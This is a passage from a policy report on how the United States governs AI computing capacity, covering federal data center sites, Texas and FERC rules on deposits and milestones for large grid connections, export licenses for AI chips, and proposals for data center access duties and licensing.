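The largest project is at Portsmouth, which was not one of the four sites. The department announced it in March 2026, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). In August, OpenAI joined SB Energy, Nvidia and the department in what Shillcock's *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (2026) describes as a six-year construction project. In October, an assistant energy secretary was still promoting Portsmouth as a future site of what could be the world's largest data center,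 according to Steffen's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (2026). No new AI data center is known to be running at any of the five sites, almost a year after the January 2025 order's target for starting construction.

### Deposits and milestones for grid connections

A gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, so the Paducah campus alone could use as much electricity as 1.35 million homes. Utilities have to plan lines and power plants for such customers years ahead. A developer that has not chosen a site has good reason to ask several utilities for power at once, and the utilities may not know they are planning for the same data center. If the utilities build for every request, their other customers may have to pay for equipment nobody uses.

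Texas, whose main grid is largely outside federal regulation, addressed this in Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025. The law sets the threshold for its connection standards at 75 megawatts unless the state's Public Utility Commission chooses a lower one. A customer above the threshold has to do four things:

1. Pay at least $100,000 for the first study of its request.
2. Show that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the site.
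3. Disclose any similar request in Texas that might lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one.
4. Prove its financial commitment, for example by posting security for each megawatt.

The study fee alone will not deter a well-funded developer, since it is a millionth of the planned investment at Paducah. The security and the disclosure should be more effective, because the security grows with the size of the request and the disclosure lets planners avoid counting a project twice. Texas also imposes a duty that continues after connection. Large users that connect after 2025 must be able to cut their consumption when the grid operator would otherwise have to disconnect other customers.

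The commission and the utilities check the applications, and a customer that does not meet the standards cannot proceed with its request. The commission's rules, more than the law, determine how much security a customer posts and when it gets the money back.

The federal rules are less settled. On October 23, 2025, the Energy Secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts, according to FERC. The Energy Department proposed that each large user pay a standard deposit for studies and the full cost of the network upgrades it required. The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties, according to White & Case.

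In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic states, to improve its service for large users, including data centers built next to power plants (BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*). In May 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced *S. 4559* (2026), which would require FERC to issue a final rule for the whole country.

In June 2026, FERC sent separate orders to six regional grid operators, telling each to propose better terms or defend its existing ones. This was faster than making a national rule, which American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* estimates would have taken two to five years. Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms* reports that the operators had until August 17 to respond and that FERC left open whether it would later act on utilities outside these regions.

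FERC suggested that the new procedures apply to facilities above 50 megawatts and that grid operators finish their studies within 60 to 90 days. RMI, an energy research group, reports that FERC also wanted financial deposits or milestones, along with disclosure, to reduce duplicate requests. These are guidelines for the operators' filings. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) notes that FERC did not impose a single national tariff (the binding terms on which a grid operator provides service).

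Much depends on when a developer gets its deposit back. Suppose a company needs 500 megawatts at one site but requests that much at five, each in a region that requires a deposit of $10,000 per megawatt. It posts $5 million for each site and later drops four.

- If it forfeits the deposit when it withdraws, the four spare requests cost it 4 × $5 million = $20 million.
- If it gets the money back after a year, they cost only the return it could have earned elsewhere. At 7 percent, that is 4 × $350,000 = $1.4 million.

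The refundable deposit may still screen out applicants without funding, but it would hardly discourage a large technology company from keeping several options open. Making companies forfeit the deposit when a project fails would discourage this, but it would also punish those whose projects failed for reasons outside their control, such as a refused permit.

Milestones test a company's progress rather than its wealth. A company that has bought land or ordered equipment for one site is less likely to be doing the same at four others. But someone has to check the evidence and decide what happens when a company misses a milestone. Under FERC's approach, each region's tariff must cover this, along with the refund rules and whether the buyer of a site keeps its place in line. Once FERC accepts a tariff, the operator needs the agency's permission to depart from it.

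### Export licenses for chips

Export licenses come closest to rationing computing power itself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may ship advanced AI chips from the United States to many other countries. An ordinary license covers particular goods, buyers and uses, and BIS can add conditions.

In January 2025, BIS went further and adopted a rule that would have capped the total computing power most countries could import. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Limits on quantity returned in a narrower form in January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider license applications for some chips bound for China, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. Among other things, the exporter had to meet these conditions:

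- Total shipments of the chip to China, measured by processing power, could not exceed half of what the company shipped to American customers.
- Sales to China could not cause shortages in the United States or take up manufacturing capacity needed for American orders.
- The buyer had to have adequate security and screen its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before shipment.

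Under the first condition, the limit on a company's chip shipments to China depends on its American sales. A company that ships a million of these chips in the United States can send up to 500,000 to China, and if its American sales double, so does its limit. The cap therefore controls China's share of a product's sales more than the total computing power China receives.

The government has also asked for money. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. That arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026, the government instead put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Manufacturers make most of these chips abroad and have to bring them in for testing, so the tariff also applies to chips bound for China.

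The Gulf states gained access to AI chips in exchange for investment. Under a framework announced in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates committed to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. That November, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

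Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. BIS can compare sales figures, and a laboratory can measure a chip before it leaves. It is harder to observe how a buyer uses the chips afterward, because an official inspection abroad usually needs the other government's cooperation and a customer can use the chips remotely from a third country. The investment promise is also hard to check, because a data center takes years to build and the chips may arrive first.

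Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the civil fine for an unlawful export can reach twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the government can bar a company from exporting. BIS can also suspend or revoke a license without notice, or revise it to tighten or relax the conditions. A license holder needs written approval from BIS to transfer its license to another company.

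### Proposals for access duties and licenses

No one needs one of these permissions just to run a large data center on private land in the United States, and none of the permissions in force requires its holder to serve everyone who asks. Of the several proposals that would go further, the January 2025 order came closest to taking effect. Section 4 of the order, which set its lease terms, does not mention spectrum.

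The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a few companies dominate the chips and cloud computing on which AI depends. Among other remedies, they propose nondiscrimination rules that would bar a cloud company from favoring its own AI products or chosen partners over other customers. They model these rules on the regulation of networks and utilities, such as railroads and telephone companies, which have long had to serve customers on equal terms. The rules would apply to every company in a position of control, whether or not it had bought anything from the government.

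Microsoft's 2023 paper *Governing AI* proposed licensing data centers. Developers of the most capable models would have to run them in licensed facilities. The operators of those facilities would have to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and safety, and to know who their customers were, a duty Microsoft borrowed from banking. The proposal is meant to prevent dangerous uses, so it would restrict access, whereas Narechania and Sitaraman would widen it. Microsoft runs many of the data centers that would need a license, and a demanding standard could make it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

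Both are outlines rather than draft laws, and they leave legislators to decide the fines, who could grant exceptions, and whether an owner could sell its license along with the data center.

So far, computing capacity for public use has come from donations and purchases. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot program that the National Science Foundation started in January 2024, offers researchers computing power from federal agencies and from companies that contribute voluntarily. The CREATE AI Act, a bill that would make the program permanent, would not require data center owners to set aside capacity, so the amount available would depend on what Congress funds and what companies donate.
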